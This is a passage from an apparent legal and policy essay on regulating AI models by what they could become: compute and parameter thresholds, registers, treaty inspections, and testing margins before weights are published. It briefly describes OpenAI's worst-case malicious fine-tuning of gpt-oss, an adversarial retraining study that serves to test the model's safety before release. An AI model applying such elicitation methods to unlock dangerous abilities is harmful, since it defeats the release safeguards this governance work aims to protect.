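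The comparison with other open models was also uneven, because none of them received the same malicious training. This probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous beside them than it is, which is the safer error before a release. A law that copied the method would face a larger problem. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out. A legal test would therefore also need a fixed level of ability. o3 could serve as one only because OpenAI had already decided that it was below High, and a regulator would need a reference model whose status both sides accepted.

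The study does not show what an attacker with ten times the budget could do, and OpenAI did not claim that it does. But the study could have found, within the stated budget, that retrained gpt-oss far exceeded o3, and that finding would presumably have stopped the release.

### Work for the standard without a limit

A standard with a limit is better in almost every respect for deciding whether an owner has broken the law. The unlimited standard might still be useful where the consequences are milder than the loss of a model.

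A legislature could give merely possible capability as its reason for a compute threshold, in a preamble or a statement of purpose. Scher and colleagues come close to this. They would prefer to limit training by the abilities of the resulting model, but nobody can confidently predict those beforehand, so they use compute as a proxy. Their treaty presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. When an inspector finds an illegal run, neither the inspector nor the owner has to prove anything about what the model could do. The harm from false alarms is the same as under a compute threshold with no stated reason, because the threshold alone determines which runs are illegal.

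The reason for a compute threshold matters when someone revises it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel meet regularly and lower the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. It recommends measuring performance with broad tests of ability and leaving a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The panel would know what to look at, and why the number should change, if the statute gave potential capability as its purpose rather than only stating a number.

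The stated reason could do harm, however, if it is too broad. The European guidelines presume that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, but they exempt a model that can only transcribe speech, even if it took 10^24 FLOP. If the stated purpose were to control whatever models could become, a court would have no good ground for exempting either the transcription model or the weather model. Drafters who want exemptions should give a narrower reason, such as that models of this size often acquire dangerous abilities with modest further training.

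The unlimited standard could also trigger a duty to notify a regulator, or to admit an inspector, without any finding of breach. M's owner would register M and could keep it. Nobody would have to prove that M lacks C, and a false alarm would mean filling in a form and perhaps receiving a visit. If someone later invented a cheap way to bring C out of 70-billion-parameter models, the regulator would know from the register who held them and could act within days.

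A parameter count would produce the same register, and owners could apply it without an expert. The regulator could publish the smallest size known to be enough for C and update it when a smaller model succeeds. This would also fix the lack of notice that makes the unlimited standard so awkward in criminal law. A compute threshold would be worse here because it is harder to check from a file of weights. In either case, the regulator would need to exempt most copies. At the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face listed over a million models, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

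A notice requirement can also become a permission requirement. Under the draft treaty, anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it first, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it. Either country's inspectors can refuse, so a false alarm can stop the run.

The idea of potential capability is nonetheless hardest to avoid for planned runs, because no model exists to test and people can only discuss what the run could produce. But a plan specifies the compute, the data and the method, so the question concerns one procedure instead of every possible one. Nobody can prove in advance that the run won't produce C, but inspectors can test partly trained versions as it proceeds. The treaty allows them to demand these versions and to pause a run that shows worrying abilities.

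A compute rule would handle many plans well enough. A plan for 10^23 FLOP uses one-fortieth of the compute of the smallest run known to have produced C from scratch, so a regulator could clear it unless something else about it looked odd. A compute limit alone gets the weather model and the distilled model wrong, and a review of the whole plan does better in such cases. The treaty requires developers to submit their code and data, so an inspector would see that the weather model will learn only from weather records and that the distilled model will learn from a model that already does C.

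A false alarm at this stage delays or cancels a run. That can be expensive if a company has thousands of chips waiting, but nobody loses a model they already have, and the developer can change the plan and apply again. The review has to be limited to the planned run and any further training the developer intends. If inspectors also had to consider everything that anyone might do to the model afterwards, they would again be judging models by their parameter count.

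### Before steps that nobody can undo

The case for ignoring limits on effort is strongest just before an irreversible step, such as publishing M's weights. After publication, anyone can train M for as long as copies survive, and a limit based on today's attackers may be too low in five years.

Even here, the unlimited standard settles the question too quickly, because it permanently bars the developer of M, or of any other model with 30 billion parameters or more, from taking the step. A false alarm would usually only delay the step, since the developer could keep using the model and ask again next year. But under this standard no evidence could change the answer, because the developer can't prove that the model lacks the capability. A limit on size would have the same effect and be simpler to apply.

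A test with a generous margin works better. Suppose the legislature worries about attackers with 10^23 FLOP, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. In two years, an attacker with 10^23 FLOP could do roughly what takes 9 × 10^23 today. To clear M for two years, testers should try to bring out C with at least 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and to clear it for three years they need at least 2.7 × 10^24. This assumes that the compute needed for fine-tuning and for training from scratch falls at the same rate, which nobody has established, and that extra compute today can stand in for better methods later.

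The calculation also shows that a margin is useful only up to about three years and four months ahead. At that point, the figure for the test equals the 4 × 10^24 FLOP needed to reach C from scratch today, so the attacker with 10^23 FLOP could train a model with C from nothing, given the data and the skill. Withholding M would still have allowed three years to prepare defences, but it would no longer stop that attacker.
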